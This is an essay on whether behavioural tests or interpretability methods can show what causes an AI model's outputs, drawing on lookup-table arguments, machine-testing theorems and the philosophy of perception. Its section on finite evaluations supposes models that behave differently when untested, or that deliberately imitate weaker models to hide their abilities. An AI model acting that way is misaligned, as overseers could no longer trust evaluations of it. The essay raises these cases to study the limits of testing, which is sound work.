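# Whether Behaviour Can Show What Causes an AI Model's Outputs

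## What would it take to show what causes a model's output?

An AI model can give a correct answer for more than one reason. A model that describes a photograph accurately may have based its description on the photograph, or it may have described what such photographs usually show. Researchers want to know which, because a model that relies on what is usual will fail when a photograph is unusual. They have two broad sources of evidence. Behavioural tests give a model inputs and record its outputs, while interpretability methods examine or alter its internal workings. The question of what each source can establish belongs to AI research and also to the philosophy of perception, where philosophers have long asked how seeing a thing differs from having an experience that merely happens to match it.

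Most of the difficulty shows up in a small example with three devices that each report whether a lamp is on. The camera device reports what it registers through a camera pointed at the lamp. The timer device has no camera and is set to report "on" during the lamp's usual hours, say six to eleven in the evening. The decoy device has both a working camera aimed at the lamp and a timer, but its reports come only from the timer.

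While the lamp keeps its usual hours, all three devices give the same reports, so observing them then won't tell you which is which. If someone switches the lamp on at three in the morning, the camera device reports "on", while the timer device and the decoy still report "off". Switching the lamp can't distinguish the timer device from the decoy, because the lamp doesn't affect either one's reports. Someone has to open the cases to find out which of the two contains a camera. Even then, a technician who measures the signal on the decoy's camera wire will find that it follows the lamp, and may wrongly conclude that the reports come from the camera. The technician can show that the signal doesn't affect the report by forcing the wire to a different value and finding that the report stays the same.

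### Three claims about an internal state

Linking the lamp to the report involves three separate claims: that a state inside the device carries information about the lamp, that the lamp produced that state, and that the state produced the report.

| State inside the device | Carries information about the lamp? | Did the lamp produce it? | Does it produce the report? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera signal in the camera device | Yes | Yes | Yes |
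| Timer reading in the timer device | Yes, while the lamp keeps its hours | No | Yes |
| Camera signal in the decoy device | Yes | Yes | No |
| Timer reading in the decoy device | Yes, while the lamp keeps its hours | No | Yes |

Carrying information is the weakest of these. *Representation in large language models* (Yetman, 2025) uses the standard measure, mutual information: I(X, Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y). H(X) is the average uncertainty about X, and H(X|Y) is the uncertainty that remains once Y is known. Smoke carries information about fire because learning that there is smoke reduces uncertainty about whether there is fire. If the lamp is on half the time, the uncertainty about it is one bit. Knowing the state of a timer that always matches the lamp removes the whole bit. If the timer matches nine times in ten, with errors equally common whether the lamp is on or off, knowing its state removes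 a little over half. Fire carries as much information about smoke as smoke does about fire, so mutual information can't be used to tell which caused the other, or whether something else caused both.

*Tracking* adds the claim about origin. An internal state tracks a feature of the environment when that feature causes the state to vary with it. Both cameras track the lamp, but neither timer does, even though the timers carry the same information on an ordinary evening.

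A state can track something without affecting what a system does. Tree rings, an example in *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026), carry information about a tree's age even though no system reads them. Yetman's example is a map of Toronto, which carries information about both the city's streets and the ink available where it was printed. A walker's route depends on the streets but not on the ink. Yetman's proposed jointly sufficient conditions for a state to be a representation therefore include both carrying information and playing a causal role in the system's behaviour. When the whole chain holds, the report is *grounded* in the lamp, meaning that the lamp causes it, rather than something that usually accompanies the lamp. An accurate report that lacks the right connection resembles what philosophers call veridical hallucination.

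### Observing and intervening

Watching the lamp and the reports on ordinary evenings is observation. It shows that they go together, but they would also go together if the schedule caused both. Switching the lamp at an hour chosen by coin toss is an intervention. The experimenter overrides whatever normally sets the lamp, so the schedule no longer affects it. If the lamp and the reports still agree more often than chance would predict, the lamp must be affecting the reports.

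Two systems are *behaviourally equivalent* when they give the same outputs across a stated set of tests, so a claim of equivalence means little unless it specifies the tests. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, defines this precisely for AI evaluation, calling two hypotheses about a system equivalent under a testing regime if they predict the same probabilities for every dataset the regime could produce. This implies nothing about behaviour outside that regime. All three devices are equivalent if the tests cover only ordinary evenings. The timer device and the decoy remain equivalent even if the tests cover every possible switching of the lamp, and they stop being equivalent only if the tests also include examining the wires. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (2026) defines a stricter "mechanism-enriched" equivalence that includes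 tests of this kind, comparing internal readings and the effects of internal changes as well as outputs.

Most AI benchmarks are fixed lists of questions that produce a score. Cherep, Singh and Maes (2026), in *Position*, argue that such scores often fail to identify the property of interest, because two systems can reach the same score by different strategies. They call for tests that vary a system's surroundings and record how its behaviour changes. Their example from robotics is a real counterpart of the timer device. *An Open-Loop Baseline for Reinforcement Learning Locomotion Tasks* (2023) describes a walking controller that reads no sensors. Each joint follows a sine wave in time, with a few tens of adjustable numbers for the whole robot. On the usual benchmarks, it is competitive with learned controllers that do use sensors. Sensor noise makes the learned controllers much worse but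 does not affect the sine-wave controller. Likewise, the timer device would outlast the camera device if somebody covered the lens. A disturbance can therefore reveal a difference in mechanism even when the system that tracks its surroundings performs worse.

One change is seldom enough, however. A device that passes the three-in-the-morning test might be responding to the lamp's heat, or to the click of the switch. Khanbayov, Sohail and colleagues (2026), in *One Perturbation Is Not Enough*, calculate how many changes such a test needs. In their example a model watches a video of a droplet falling past a ruler and reports its speed. The correct answer depends on three inputs: the distance the droplet moves in pixels, the number of millimetres per pixel according to the ruler, and the frame rate. Suppose the model's answer is proportional to v₁^θ₁ · v₂^θ₂ · v₃^θ₃, where the v's are the inputs.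 An exponent of zero means that the model ignores that input, and a correct measurer has all three exponents equal to one. Multiply the inputs by a₁, a₂ and a₃, and the logarithm of the ratio between the new answer and the old is

θ₁ log a₁ + θ₂ log a₂ + θ₃ log a₃.

Each change therefore yields one linear equation, and three unknown exponents require three independent equations. Relabelling the ruler so that every pixel stands for twice the distance should double the reported speed. If the answer doesn't change, the model ignores the ruler, but it may still be following the droplet or it may be giving a stock number. Enlarging the whole picture, including the droplet and ruler, separates these possibilities, because the answer will grow if the model follows the droplet and stay the same if it gives a stock number. Enlargement cannot replace relabelling, because a correct measurer's answer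 also stays the same when the picture grows. The frame rate needs a separate change, and making any of these changes larger adds no information.

The calculation covers only models whose answers follow such a power law. *SIFT* (2026), a paper on checking the reasoning that language models write out, proves more generally that if two mechanisms respond identically to every available intervention, neither a better detector nor more data of the same kind can tell them apart.

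Khanbayov and colleagues also warn that scores can mislead. If a test presents the ruler in three conditions equally often, a model that never uses it can still be right a third of the time. In the lamp example, the timer device scores 90 percent if only one trial in ten falls outside the lamp's usual hours.

### Opening the case of a neural network

A neural network, the kind of system behind current AI models, turns its input into numbers and passes them through a series of layers, each computing new numbers from earlier ones. The numbers between input and output are its *activations*, and a network's "internal state" mainly means these. A language model outputs a probability for each possible next fragment of text. Training adjusts the network until its outputs are good, and no engineer writes the resulting procedure. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the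 Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, that designers specify how a model learns but not what it learns.

The meter on the wire corresponds to a *probe*, a small classifier that researchers train to read some feature, such as a word's part of speech, from a model's activations. A successful probe shows that the activations carry information about the feature. Forcing the wire corresponds to an *internal intervention*, in which researchers change the activations while holding the input fixed and see whether the output changes.

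*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) explains such interventions with a small circuit. Four inputs, each 0 or 1, feed two gates in pairs. Each gate gives 1 if its two inputs match and 0 if they differ, and a final gate compares the two results by the same rule. When all the inputs are 0, both gates give 1, and so does the final gate. If someone leaves the inputs at 0 but forces one of the first two gates to 0, the value it would have had if its inputs had differed, the final output changes to 0. The forced value overrides whatever the gate's inputs would have produced, so the gate itself must account for the change. In a neural network, researchers can run the model on a second input, copy some of its activations, and paste them into a run on the first, which they call *activation patching*. Neuroscientists cannot intervene this precisely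 in a brain, but with artificial networks, as Geiger and colleagues observe, computing power is nearly the only limit. This applies only to people who have the model itself, as outsiders who use it through a company's service often see only its outputs.

Researchers can measure how much the presence of information in a model differs from its influence on the output. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) compares two Llama language models, with about one billion and three billion parameters, on questions that include a cue capable of swaying the answer. The cue changed the larger model's answer in 63.8 percent of cases and the smaller model's in 29.7 percent. Yet the cue was almost equally easy to recover from their activations, with a score of 0.955 for the larger model and 0.941 for the smaller, where 1 would be perfect. Reading the activations can therefore miss a twofold difference in influence,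 which in this case was visible in the models' behaviour. Two models are too few to show that size explains the difference.

Internal interventions also depend on behaviour, because their results appear in the model's output. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues therefore argue in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) that the usual contrast between behavioural and internal approaches is misleading. In their view, an internal component explains something only when researchers can show what it contributes to the behaviour of the whole model.

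### What counts as the environment

For the three devices, the environment is a lamp. For an AI model, it can be the text or image in the input, the results from tools such as a web search, or the world that all of these describe. Suppose a model answers questions about a photograph of a lamp. Switching the lamp off after the photograph was taken will not change the answers, but retouching the photograph may, even if the lamp stays the same. An experiment with retouched photographs therefore tests whether the answers depend on the image. To tell whether they also depend on the lamp, an experimenter would need to know how the photograph was made.

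Williams and colleagues ask whether language models represent causal information about real things or only the grammar and distribution of words. Yetman argues that representations drive some of these models' behaviour, but stays neutral on whether those representations are of the text or the world.

Tools give a model somewhat more direct contact with the world. Cherep and colleagues contrast static systems, such as a spam filter that maps each message to a verdict, with *agents*, whose actions affect what they encounter next. In one experiment, software sat between a shopping agent and the web and altered the prices, ratings and other details on the pages the agent received. The experimenters could attribute a change in the agent's choice to the detail they had altered, and they found agents far more sensitive than human shoppers to every kind of signal they varied. They did not alter the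 products themselves, so the experiment shows only that the agent's choices depended on what the page displayed.

### Two opposed positions

On one view, enough behaviour settles the question. Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment in the journal *Nature*, point out that nobody looks inside other people's heads to verify that they understand. *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, on the philosophy site Daily Nous, quotes them as saying "We infer it from behaviour, conversation and problem-solving", and they would hold machines to the same standard. A stronger version, interpretationism, holds that a system believes something if treating it as a rational believer predicts its actions well enough, and that there is nothing more to having a belief. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, test whether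 language models meet that standard, without endorsing it. In each of three domains, one of them screening patients for kidney disease, they asked models for 16 different judgements or decisions on each of 500 cases. From some of the responses they inferred a single number, the model's degree of belief, and used it to predict the rest. The predictions put responses in the right order roughly 80 to 95 percent of the time for highly capable models, but did much worse for weaker ones. That is good evidence that something like a single state underlies many answers, but it doesn't show where the state came from. The timer device's answers about the lamp would be just as consistent, however one phrased the questions.

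On the opposing view, only evidence about how a system works can show what causes its output. Barez and colleagues argue that two models may behave identically while one relies on sound features and the other on brittle shortcuts, and that nobody can tell them apart without looking inside until one fails in use. The philosopher Tim Maudlin, in a comment at Daily Nous, objects to Chen and colleagues that a large enough lookup table, with a stored reply for everything anyone might type, could pass any conversational test without intelligence. Maudlin accepts that people judge one another by behaviour, but only against a background of knowledge about how humans produce it. Similarly, a shopper can recognise real fruit at a glance, but not after learning that many people are manufacturing imitations. Vannacci (2026), in *AI and the human mind*, goes further and holds that we already know the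 mechanism of language models, statistical prediction of the next piece of text, and that this suffices to explain what they do. But prediction is the training goal, and many different computations can achieve it. Training a device to match the lamp on ordinary evenings could produce the camera device, the timer device or the decoy, and knowing the goal would not reveal which.

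## Can two systems pass all the same tests and work differently inside?

The lookup table that Maudlin describes goes back to 1956, when Claude Shannon and John McCarthy raised it as an objection to the test Alan Turing had proposed six years earlier. In Turing's test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, and the machine passes if the judge can't tell which is which. Shannon and McCarthy observed that a designer could in principle choose a reply in advance for every possible input. A machine with this "dictionary" would pass without doing anything we usually call thinking. *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (Ned Block, 1981) developed the idea into a full argument, and most later discussion starts from that version.

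### A table of sensible replies

Block argues against a definition of intelligence as the capacity to reply sensibly to any sequence of remarks, including remarks nobody will ever make. Because the definition concerns a capacity, it counts as intelligent both a paralysed person who cannot reply and a clever person who pretends to be stupid. Block wanted to find the best behavioural definition he could before offering a counterexample.

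People can type only so many characters in an hour, so only finitely many hour-long conversations are possible. In some of them, the second speaker always replies sensibly. A large team with enough time could list all of these, perhaps by imagining how one particular person would answer (Block suggests his Aunt Bertha). The machine in the counterexample stores this list. When the judge types a sentence A, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B. When the judge then types C, the machine finds the conversations that begin with A, B and C, and types the fourth sentence of one of those. This continues until the hour is up.

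The machine replies sensibly to anything, so it meets the definition, but Block says it "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a good pun, a programmer thought of the pun and stored it for that exact point in the conversation. Block compares it to someone who plays two chess grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves against the other. The play is brilliant on both boards, but the grandmasters came up with all the moves, and a spectator who saw only one board could not know this.

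Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processing that produces it, a view he calls psychologism. His view requires only that some ways of producing the right behaviour don't count as intelligent, not that the processing resemble ours. He thinks it would be crude chauvinism to call Martians unintelligent if they talked and traded with us and wrote for our journals but turned out to have a quite different psychology.

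Philosophers have disputed the verdict. Ben-Yami (2005), in *Behaviorism and psychologism*, holds that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not the process behind it, shows that it lacks intelligence. McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, considers how the table could be made. Suppose cognitive science one day produces a program that models a human mind. An automatic procedure could run the program on every possible hour of input and store the results, much as programmers speed up ordinary software by computing answers in advance. The table would be an optimised version of the program, "with the same intelligence, just a shorter lifespan". No person would have written its replies, so the intelligence could not be credited to a human writer. McDermott concludes that anyone who grants mental states to the program should grant them to the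 table too.

Even if McDermott is right about what to call the table, two different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour. The program works out a reply during the conversation while the table retrieves one, and the judge can't tell which is happening as long as the table covers everything the test records. McDermott notes that the table would have to include timing, since Aunt Bertha would take longer to divide 40,803 by 203 than to add 347 and 702. Each stored reply therefore needs a stored delay for every character.

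The table's replies depend on what the judge types, but not on anything else that happens after the programmers finish. Block considers a judge who asks about the latest events in the Middle East. He answers that the programmers could imitate an intelligent Robinson Crusoe who has heard no news for twenty-five years. That is a fair defence of a counterexample to a definition, but it also means that the machine, like the timer device in the lamp example, makes correct statements about the present only when events go as its makers expected.

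### Does the table's size rule it out?

The table would be too large to build. Block uses the psychologist George Miller's estimate that there are 10³⁰ grammatical sentences of twenty words, supposes that 10¹⁵ of them make sense, and assumes that an hour's conversation contains a hundred sentences. That gives (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰, or 10¹⁵⁰⁰, possible conversations, while the observable universe contains about 10⁸⁰ atoms. A branching tree would be smaller because it needs only one reply to each of the judge's remarks, but fifty remarks from the judge would still produce 10⁷⁵⁰ branches.

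Block answers that his machine only has to be logically possible, since even an imaginary counterexample refutes a definition. But someone testing a real machine wants to know what is inside it, not how to define intelligence, so they can ignore machines that couldn't exist. Copeland and Proudfoot, whom McDermott discusses, defend Turing similarly, arguing that he claimed only that in the actual world, machines that pass would think.

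Shieber (2006), in *Does the Turing Test Demonstrate Intelligence or Not?*, estimates how long a conversation a lookup table could handle. Each additional bit of unpredictable content in the judge's remarks doubles the number of entries the table needs. Shieber puts the storage capacity of the universe at no more than 10¹²⁰ bits and, to be generous, rounds it up to 10²⁰⁰, which is about 2⁶⁷⁰. English text carries roughly one bit of information per character, so a table the size of the universe could handle only around 670 characters, or 140 words, which is less than a minute of speech. The estimate is not very sensitive to the storage figure because the length grows only with the logarithm of the storage. Rounding up by eighty orders of magnitude added fewer than 300 characters.

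A judge sees only a few conversations, however, and a table covering just those would be small. Shieber's argument therefore needs the judge to draw sequences of remarks at random from all possible ones. Suppose a machine has a general capacity if it would reply sensibly to at least half of all possible sequences, and the judge passes it only if it succeeds on three quarters of a sample. The chance that a machine without the capacity passes falls exponentially as the sample grows, and is about one in 10²⁷ with 1,000 sequences. Passing is then excellent evidence that the machine can handle far more conversations than anyone could store. Passing a fixed list of a thousand published questions isn't evidence of this, because the answers would fit in a small file.

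Block anticipated part of this. He says that anyone who adds that an intelligent system must not need exponentially growing resources has put a condition on what happens inside, and so has accepted psychologism. Shieber agrees that some such condition is needed, but thinks a behavioural test can check it, given a very weak assumption about physics. He seems right to me about memorisation, but his test excludes only that mechanism. It would not exclude the camera device, the timer device or the decoy, which are all small enough to fit on a desk. Block himself describes another compact system, a computer that simulates every neuron in someone's brain. It could keep responding for a year as easily as for an hour, and he still doubts that a machine of this general kind would be intelligent.

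Palminteri and Wu (2026), in *Beyond computational equivalence*, a paper on machine consciousness, also reject Block's machine as physically infeasible. They add that retrieving a reply would take infinitely long, so a scientist could dismiss the machine on behavioural grounds alone. This overstates the retrieval time, because a table for a one-hour conversation is finite and a tree search follows one branch at a time without reading the others. But the table would need a store larger than the universe, which signals could not cross within the hour, so a scientist could still dismiss any real machine of this kind by its behaviour.

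### Testing a sealed machine

Even with the giant table ruled out, the tester still has to decide among machines of ordinary size. The mathematician Edward Moore studied this problem in his 1956 paper "Gedanken-experiments on Sequential Machines". His machines have a finite number of internal states. Each input moves the machine from one state to another, and each state has an output. The tester can choose the inputs and read the outputs but cannot look inside the machine.

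Suppose a device has one button and a light that is on whenever someone has pressed the button an odd number of times. A tester presses it a hundred times, and the light alternates. A different device could count the presses, behave identically for the first hundred, and then stay dark permanently. It would need 101 states, one for each count from 0 to 99 and one, entered at the hundredth press, in which the light stays off whatever the tester does. Moore proved that for every machine of the kind he studied, and any finite experiment on it, some larger machine would give the same results and behave differently afterwards.

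The answer changes if the tester knows a limit on the number of states. Suppose the device has at most a hundred states, and the light has alternated through a hundred presses. Counting the start, the tester has seen the device at 101 moments, so it must have been in the same state twice. The same button always has the same effect from the same state, so the device will keep repeating the sequence of states between those two moments, and the light will keep alternating however many more times the button is pressed.

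With several buttons the tester needs more than one sequence, but a similar bound holds. Suppose we take two machines with at most n states each and group all their states, at most 2n, by current output. We then split any group in which one button takes two members to different groups, and repeat until nothing changes. If the states don't all have the same output, we start with at least two groups, and each round that splits a group adds at least one more, so the process ends within 2n − 2 rounds. Therefore, if the two machines ever respond differently to the same inputs, they do so within 2n − 2 inputs. A tester who can restart a machine can identify its behaviour by trying every sequence of that length. For ten states and two buttons, that means trying 262,144 sequences of 18 presses.

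Such bounds become useless in practice as the number of states grows. A lock with ten states and two buttons might open only after one particular sequence of nine presses, so a tester would have to try up to 512 sequences. With a hundred states, the number is about 6 × 10²⁹, and trying them all at a million a second would take about 20 quadrillion years. A neural network on a digital computer also has a finite number of states, but a million activations stored with 16 bits each allow up to 2 to the power of 16 million states, a limit so high that it rules out almost nothing.

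A test can also erase the information the tester wants. Suppose a dark device is in state 1, 2 or 3. Button A turns the light on only from state 3, and leaves the device in the same state whether it began in 1 or 2. Button B turns the light on only from state 1, and leaves the device in the same state whether it began in 2 or 3. The tester can tell any two states apart by pressing the right button, but pressing A first erases the difference between 1 and 2, and pressing B first erases the difference between 2 and 3. Moore showed that for some machines no single experiment recovers the starting state, even when the tester has the complete design. The final state is easier to establish, because n(n − 1)/2 inputs are enough if no two of the n states are interchangeable. Anatoly Karatsuba soon lowered this to (n − 1)(n − 2)/2 + 1, which some machines need. Several identical copies solve the problem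 of the starting state, since the tester can press a different button on each. Researchers can do this with an AI model because they can copy and restart it.

### What complete behaviour does fix

Even if a tester knew everything a device would ever do, more than one design could fit that behaviour. At least three would work for a version of the odd-or-even device that stays dark while someone presses the button and reports "odd" or "even" only on request. One has two states and switches between them at each press. Another counts to three and then returns to zero, which takes four states. A third makes a mark on a tape at each press and counts the marks when someone asks.

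| Presses so far | Report if asked | Two-state device | Four-state device | Device with a stored history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | even | E | 0 | blank tape |
| 1 | odd | O | 1 | x |
| 2 | even | E | 2 | xx |
| 3 | odd | O | 3 | xxx |
| 4 | even | E | 0 | xxxx |

Any of these devices looks the same from outside after one press as after two, but a request for a report would produce different answers. A deterministic machine's next output depends only on its state and its input, so the device must be in a different internal state in each case. The Myhill–Nerode theorem of the late 1950s builds on this idea. If some sequence of further inputs should produce different outputs after two histories, a deterministic machine that responds correctly must be in different states after them.

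Behaviour alone supports this conclusion about the inside of the device, including its causal claim. If the device started in the same state both times, only the presses can have caused the difference, so something inside tracks them.

The theorem also gives the size of the smallest machine for a job. Two histories belong to the same class if no continuation would tell them apart, and the smallest machine has one state for each class. Here the classes are odd and even, so it has two states. Larger machines must preserve this distinction but may preserve others too. The four-state device, for example, is in different states after one press and after three. A technician could tell these histories apart by reading the counter, but not from any later report. Forcing the counter from 1 to 3 would not change any later report, while forcing it from 1 to 2 would reverse them all.

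The device with the tape also differs in that it stores no separate "odd" or "even" value between requests. The tape's contents determine the answer, but the device works it out only when someone asks. A tester who knows a machine's complete behaviour can therefore work out which distinctions it must preserve, but not whether it keeps them in a compact form or as a raw record. Opening the case would show which for a device this simple, but for a large network, more than one account of the mechanism may fit what researchers find.

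Block's table is the extreme case of a raw record. Each different conversation leads to its own place in the tree, which puts the machine in a different state. If one judge says her name is Ana and another says hers is Bea, the machine will later address each of them correctly. It therefore meets the theorem's requirement, though nothing in it represents names in general. Concluding that an agent has a usable model of its environment requires stronger premises, such as success at many different goals.

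### Why the theorem says little about transformers

Most current language models are transformers, networks that produce each new fragment of text from all the text so far. The software usually saves intermediate results for the earlier text, but the model could recompute them from that text at any time. In the theorem, a machine's state is everything that carries over from the past and can affect its future output. In a transformer, that includes the text itself.

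Suppose a prompt describes someone pressing a button three times, then discusses the weather for a page, and finally asks whether the number of presses was odd. A second prompt is identical except that the person presses the button twice. A model that answers both correctly must preserve the difference between them, but the words of the prompts already do so. The model could therefore satisfy the theorem either by registering "odd" as it reads about the presses or by going back to count them when it reaches the question, like the device with the tape.

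The model computes its answer from its activations, so if the answers differ, some activations must differ at the last step. But that shows only that the model reached different answers. To find out whether it had formed a summary earlier, researchers have to read or alter the activations at that earlier point, or remove the text before asking the question.

Behaviour may reveal more about a recurrent network, which reads one fragment of text at a time, updates a fixed set of numbers and does not go back to earlier fragments. If two histories require different answers to the same later question, they must leave the network with different numbers. A network that can report any count of presses from 0 to 1,000 therefore needs at least 1,001 distinguishable states, or about ten bits of memory. Behaviour alone can establish this minimum, but not how the network arranges those bits.

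### What a finite evaluation leaves open

No evaluator sees all of an AI model's behaviour, and two formal papers from 2026 examine the consequences. Santos-Grueiro applies his definition of equivalence under a testing regime, given earlier, to alignment, which roughly means whether a model follows its developers' intended objectives and norms in every situation. He calls a hypothesis about a model verifiable under a set of tests if no other hypothesis predicts the same results. If several hypotheses do, good behaviour in the tests can't show which of them is true. His proof covers models that may behave differently when nobody is testing them, and it assumes that the range of possible models includes some that do.

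That assumption leaves rival explanations open, as the missing limit on states does in Moore's result. The device that stays dark after a hundred presses is a possible rival only if the tester can't exclude a machine with 101 states. If developers could show that a model's training makes certain hidden rules very unlikely, fewer explanations would remain plausible, but the evidence for this would come from the training, not the test scores. Santos-Grueiro accepts that testing can find actual violations and show how a model holds up against the disturbances that testers try.

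Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, considers the limits of the examiner as well as the model. Suppose an examiner can tell red from green but not scarlet from crimson. A model that can't tell red from green must answer both alike, and the examiner will notice once both have come up. A model that can also tell scarlet from crimson may answer as though it couldn't, and the examiner can't detect this from its answers. A pass therefore shows that the model draws at least the distinctions the examiner tested, but not how many more it draws. Harder questions don't solve this problem, but an examiner who can draw finer distinctions might. Adding another examiner might also help, but only if that examiner can distinguish some pair of inputs that none of the others can.

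Mahran proves that one kind of test reveals as much about a model's distinctions as any test the examiner could grade. The examiner sends an input and accepts any reply that she can't tell apart from the input. A program that just copies its input passes perfectly. Transformers raise the same difficulty, because anything with access to the full text preserves every distinction in it, whether or not it can use them. Mahran therefore treats telling inputs apart as necessary but not sufficient for competence. His formal model also assumes that nothing carries over from one test to the next, so it describes separate questions better than a long conversation.

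Behavioural tests can't show that a model lacks an ability, which matters for safety when the model is supposed to lack it. A correct answer can show that a model draws some distinction, but a wrong answer can't show that it doesn't, because a more capable model could have given the same wrong answer. If a strong model imitates a weaker one exactly, an examiner who sees only behaviour can't tell them apart.

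Palminteri and Wu accept that behaviour never proves what lies behind it, and argue that science doesn't need it to. Psychologists infer hidden processes from behaviour all the time, as the best available explanation, and revise them later. Palminteri and Wu want to assess AI models for consciousness in the same way, using Bayes' rule:

P(C | B) = P(B | C) · P(C) / P(B).

Here C is the hidden process, B is the behaviour, and P(C) is the probability of C before B is observed. The formula works for any process, not only consciousness. Suppose P(C) is 10 percent and systems with C produce B 90 percent of the time. If only 1 percent of systems without C produce B, observing B raises the probability of C to about 91 percent. If training on human text leads 80 percent of systems without C to produce B, observing B raises it to only about 11 percent. Palminteri and Wu make this point about fluent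 conversation, which used to come only from conscious beings and is no longer a reliable sign of consciousness. They think current language models are very likely not conscious.

They distinguish their principle from judging by similarity alone. An investigator has to start with an explicit hypothesis about the process and design tests that would come out differently without it. This is sound advice, and it agrees with what Cherep and colleagues ask of AI evaluations. But the formula also shows where the method stops. If two hypotheses give the behaviour the same probability, then

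P(C₁ | B) / P(C₂ | B) = P(C₁) / P(C₂),

and the evidence leaves their relative standing exactly as it was. We prefer a compact mechanism to Block's table because we know something about physics, and no conversation could supply that preference. In the same way, only prior knowledge of how people build such devices could favour the timer device over the decoy. Palminteri and Wu allow for evidence of other kinds, since they count brain recordings as observations alongside behaviour. Readings from a model's activations could enter the formula on the same terms.

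Researchers still disagree about how much weight such evidence deserves. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues, 2026) treats behaviour as one of five levels for describing a system. The others are its computations, its causal structure, its organisation as a living thing, and its relation to an environment. The paper's Bayesian model gives more weight to evidence about fine-grained organisation than to surface evidence. Its illustrative estimates of the probability that current language models are conscious range from below 0.01 to roughly 0.8. Much of that spread comes from disagreement about which level matters, which further conversation with a model would not resolve.

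## When is a correct report caused by what it describes, and when is it a lucky match?

At nine in the evening, the timer device from the lamp example reports "on" and the lamp is indeed on, yet the lamp has nothing to do with the report. Philosophers of perception have studied the same gap in human vision. Many of them hold a causal theory, on which a person sees that an object has a certain property, such as being red, only if three conditions hold:

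1. The person has a visual experience of the object as having the property.
2. The object does have the property.
3. The object's having the property causes the experience.

The first two conditions require only that the experience be accurate. An experience that meets them but not the third is a veridical hallucination.

### What the third condition adds

Two cases in *The Causal Theory of Perception* (Grice, 1961) suggest that an accurate visual impression of an object is not enough for seeing it. In the first, someone has the impression of a clock on a shelf. A clock is there, but an expert is producing the impression by stimulating the person's brain, and the impression would stay the same if somebody moved or removed the clock. Grice expects us to deny that the person sees the clock, because the clock plays no part in producing the impression. In the second, someone seems to see a pillar,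 and there is a pillar in that place, but a mirror hides it and reflects a similar pillar from elsewhere. The person sees the reflected pillar, not the hidden one. The experience matches the hidden pillar too, so the difference must lie in which pillar affects how things look.

The third condition is still too broad. The sun and the viewer's eyes also help cause a visual experience, but someone looking at a pillar doesn't thereby see their own eyes. The philosopher H. H. Price had suggested that changing the perceived object would change only part of the view, whereas changing the sun or the eyes would change all of it. Grice replies with the example of a dark night on which a separate hidden torch lights each of several objects. Changing one torch would change only part of the view, yet the viewer sees the objects and not the torches. Grice instead uses examples to identify the right kind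 of causation. The object must cause the experience in the way that a hand does when someone looks at it in good light, "whatever that kind of way may be". He leaves it to specialists in vision to explain what that way is.

Grice's cases don't strictly prove the third condition. Paul Snowdon, in an article reprinted in Noe and Thompson's *Vision and Mind* (2002), observes that they show only that some accurate experiences without a causal link are not cases of seeing. The missing link is a good explanation of why, but others are possible. Disjunctivists, who deny that seeing and hallucinating share a single kind of experience, have offered one.

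### Why neither the mechanism nor the success rate settles it

In *Veridical Hallucination and Prosthetic Vision*, the philosopher David Lewis (1980) tries to do without Grice's blank. He begins with the simple view that people see when the scene before their eyes causes an experience that matches it. An experience matches the scene to the extent that the experience's content is correct, and that content is roughly what the experience would lead almost anyone to believe.

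Lewis then describes people who meet this definition and still don't see. One is facing a wizard whose spell makes the viewer hallucinate at random, and by chance the hallucination matches the scene, including the wizard. Another is blind but has brain electrodes that always produce the experience of one particular landscape when switched on. A light meter on the person's head switches them on whenever the scene is bright enough, and one day the person happens to face such a landscape in good light. In both cases the scene causes a matching experience, but it matches only by luck.

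Lewis thinks we can't rule out the spell and light meter cases just because vision doesn't normally work that way, since requiring the normal process would exclude too many people. If scientists found that a small minority of us have visual systems that differ from everyone else's as much as AM radio differs from FM, nobody would conclude that the minority can't see. Lewis also imagines a prosthetic eye, in which a small television camera feeds a computer that stimulates the brain through electrodes, so that the wearer's experience matches the scene. He is confident that the wearer would see. The wearer of the light meter also has electrodes in the brain, so the electrodes don't disqualify that case.

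Requiring a good record doesn't help either. Someone could have lucky hallucinations for years, though this is extremely improbable, and they would still be hallucinations. A prosthetic eye with a loose wire might usually fill the wearer's vision with meaningless splotches but work perfectly whenever the wire touches its contact. The wearer sees when that happens, even if it happens only once. A long run of successes can be good evidence that a system is seeing, because luck seldom lasts, but it is neither necessary nor sufficient for seeing.

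### A range of scenes

The record of successes is close to what Lewis wants, but it lists what happened on other occasions, and what matters is what would have happened on this occasion if the scene had been different. If the light-meter wearer had faced a sunny street, they would still have had the landscape experience, whereas the wearer of a working prosthetic eye would have had an experience of a street.

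Lewis makes this exact. Write E(s) for the experience that scene s would cause. The viewer sees if the actual scene causes a matching experience and there is a large class of possible scenes, divided into many subclasses, such that

- E(s) closely matches s, for every scene s in the class, and
- E(s) differs from E(t), whenever s and t come from different subclasses.

The second clause is there because an experience with almost no content can match many scenes. The experience of pitch darkness matches any dark room, whatever furniture is in it. Similarly, the caption "a photograph" is correct for every photograph, so its accuracy doesn't show that a model has used any of them.

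The size of the class, the number of subclasses and the closeness of the match are all matters of degree, so Lewis expects borderline cases. One is the camera device, which distinguishes only two kinds of scene, lamp on and lamp off, far fewer than an eye can.

Lewis meant this as an analysis of what seeing is, but it also describes an experiment. A tester can change the scene and check whether the new report matches it. Three of Lewis's other examples are relevant to running such a test and interpreting its results.

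A system that fails on one unusual scene may still be seeing the others. For example, someone who has to do business with Martians but can't stand the sight of them might get a hypnotist to make every Martian look like a nice black cat. This person would still see perfectly well when no Martians are around.

Another example shows why testers have to set the scene themselves. A man hallucinates at random, and a computer predicts each hallucination from his brain states a few seconds earlier, then shows a matching picture on a screen in front of him. An observer could keep comparing the screen with his experience and never find a mismatch, yet the screen has no effect on him, because his earlier brain states cause both. If a tester overrode the computer and showed a different picture, his experience would not change to match it.

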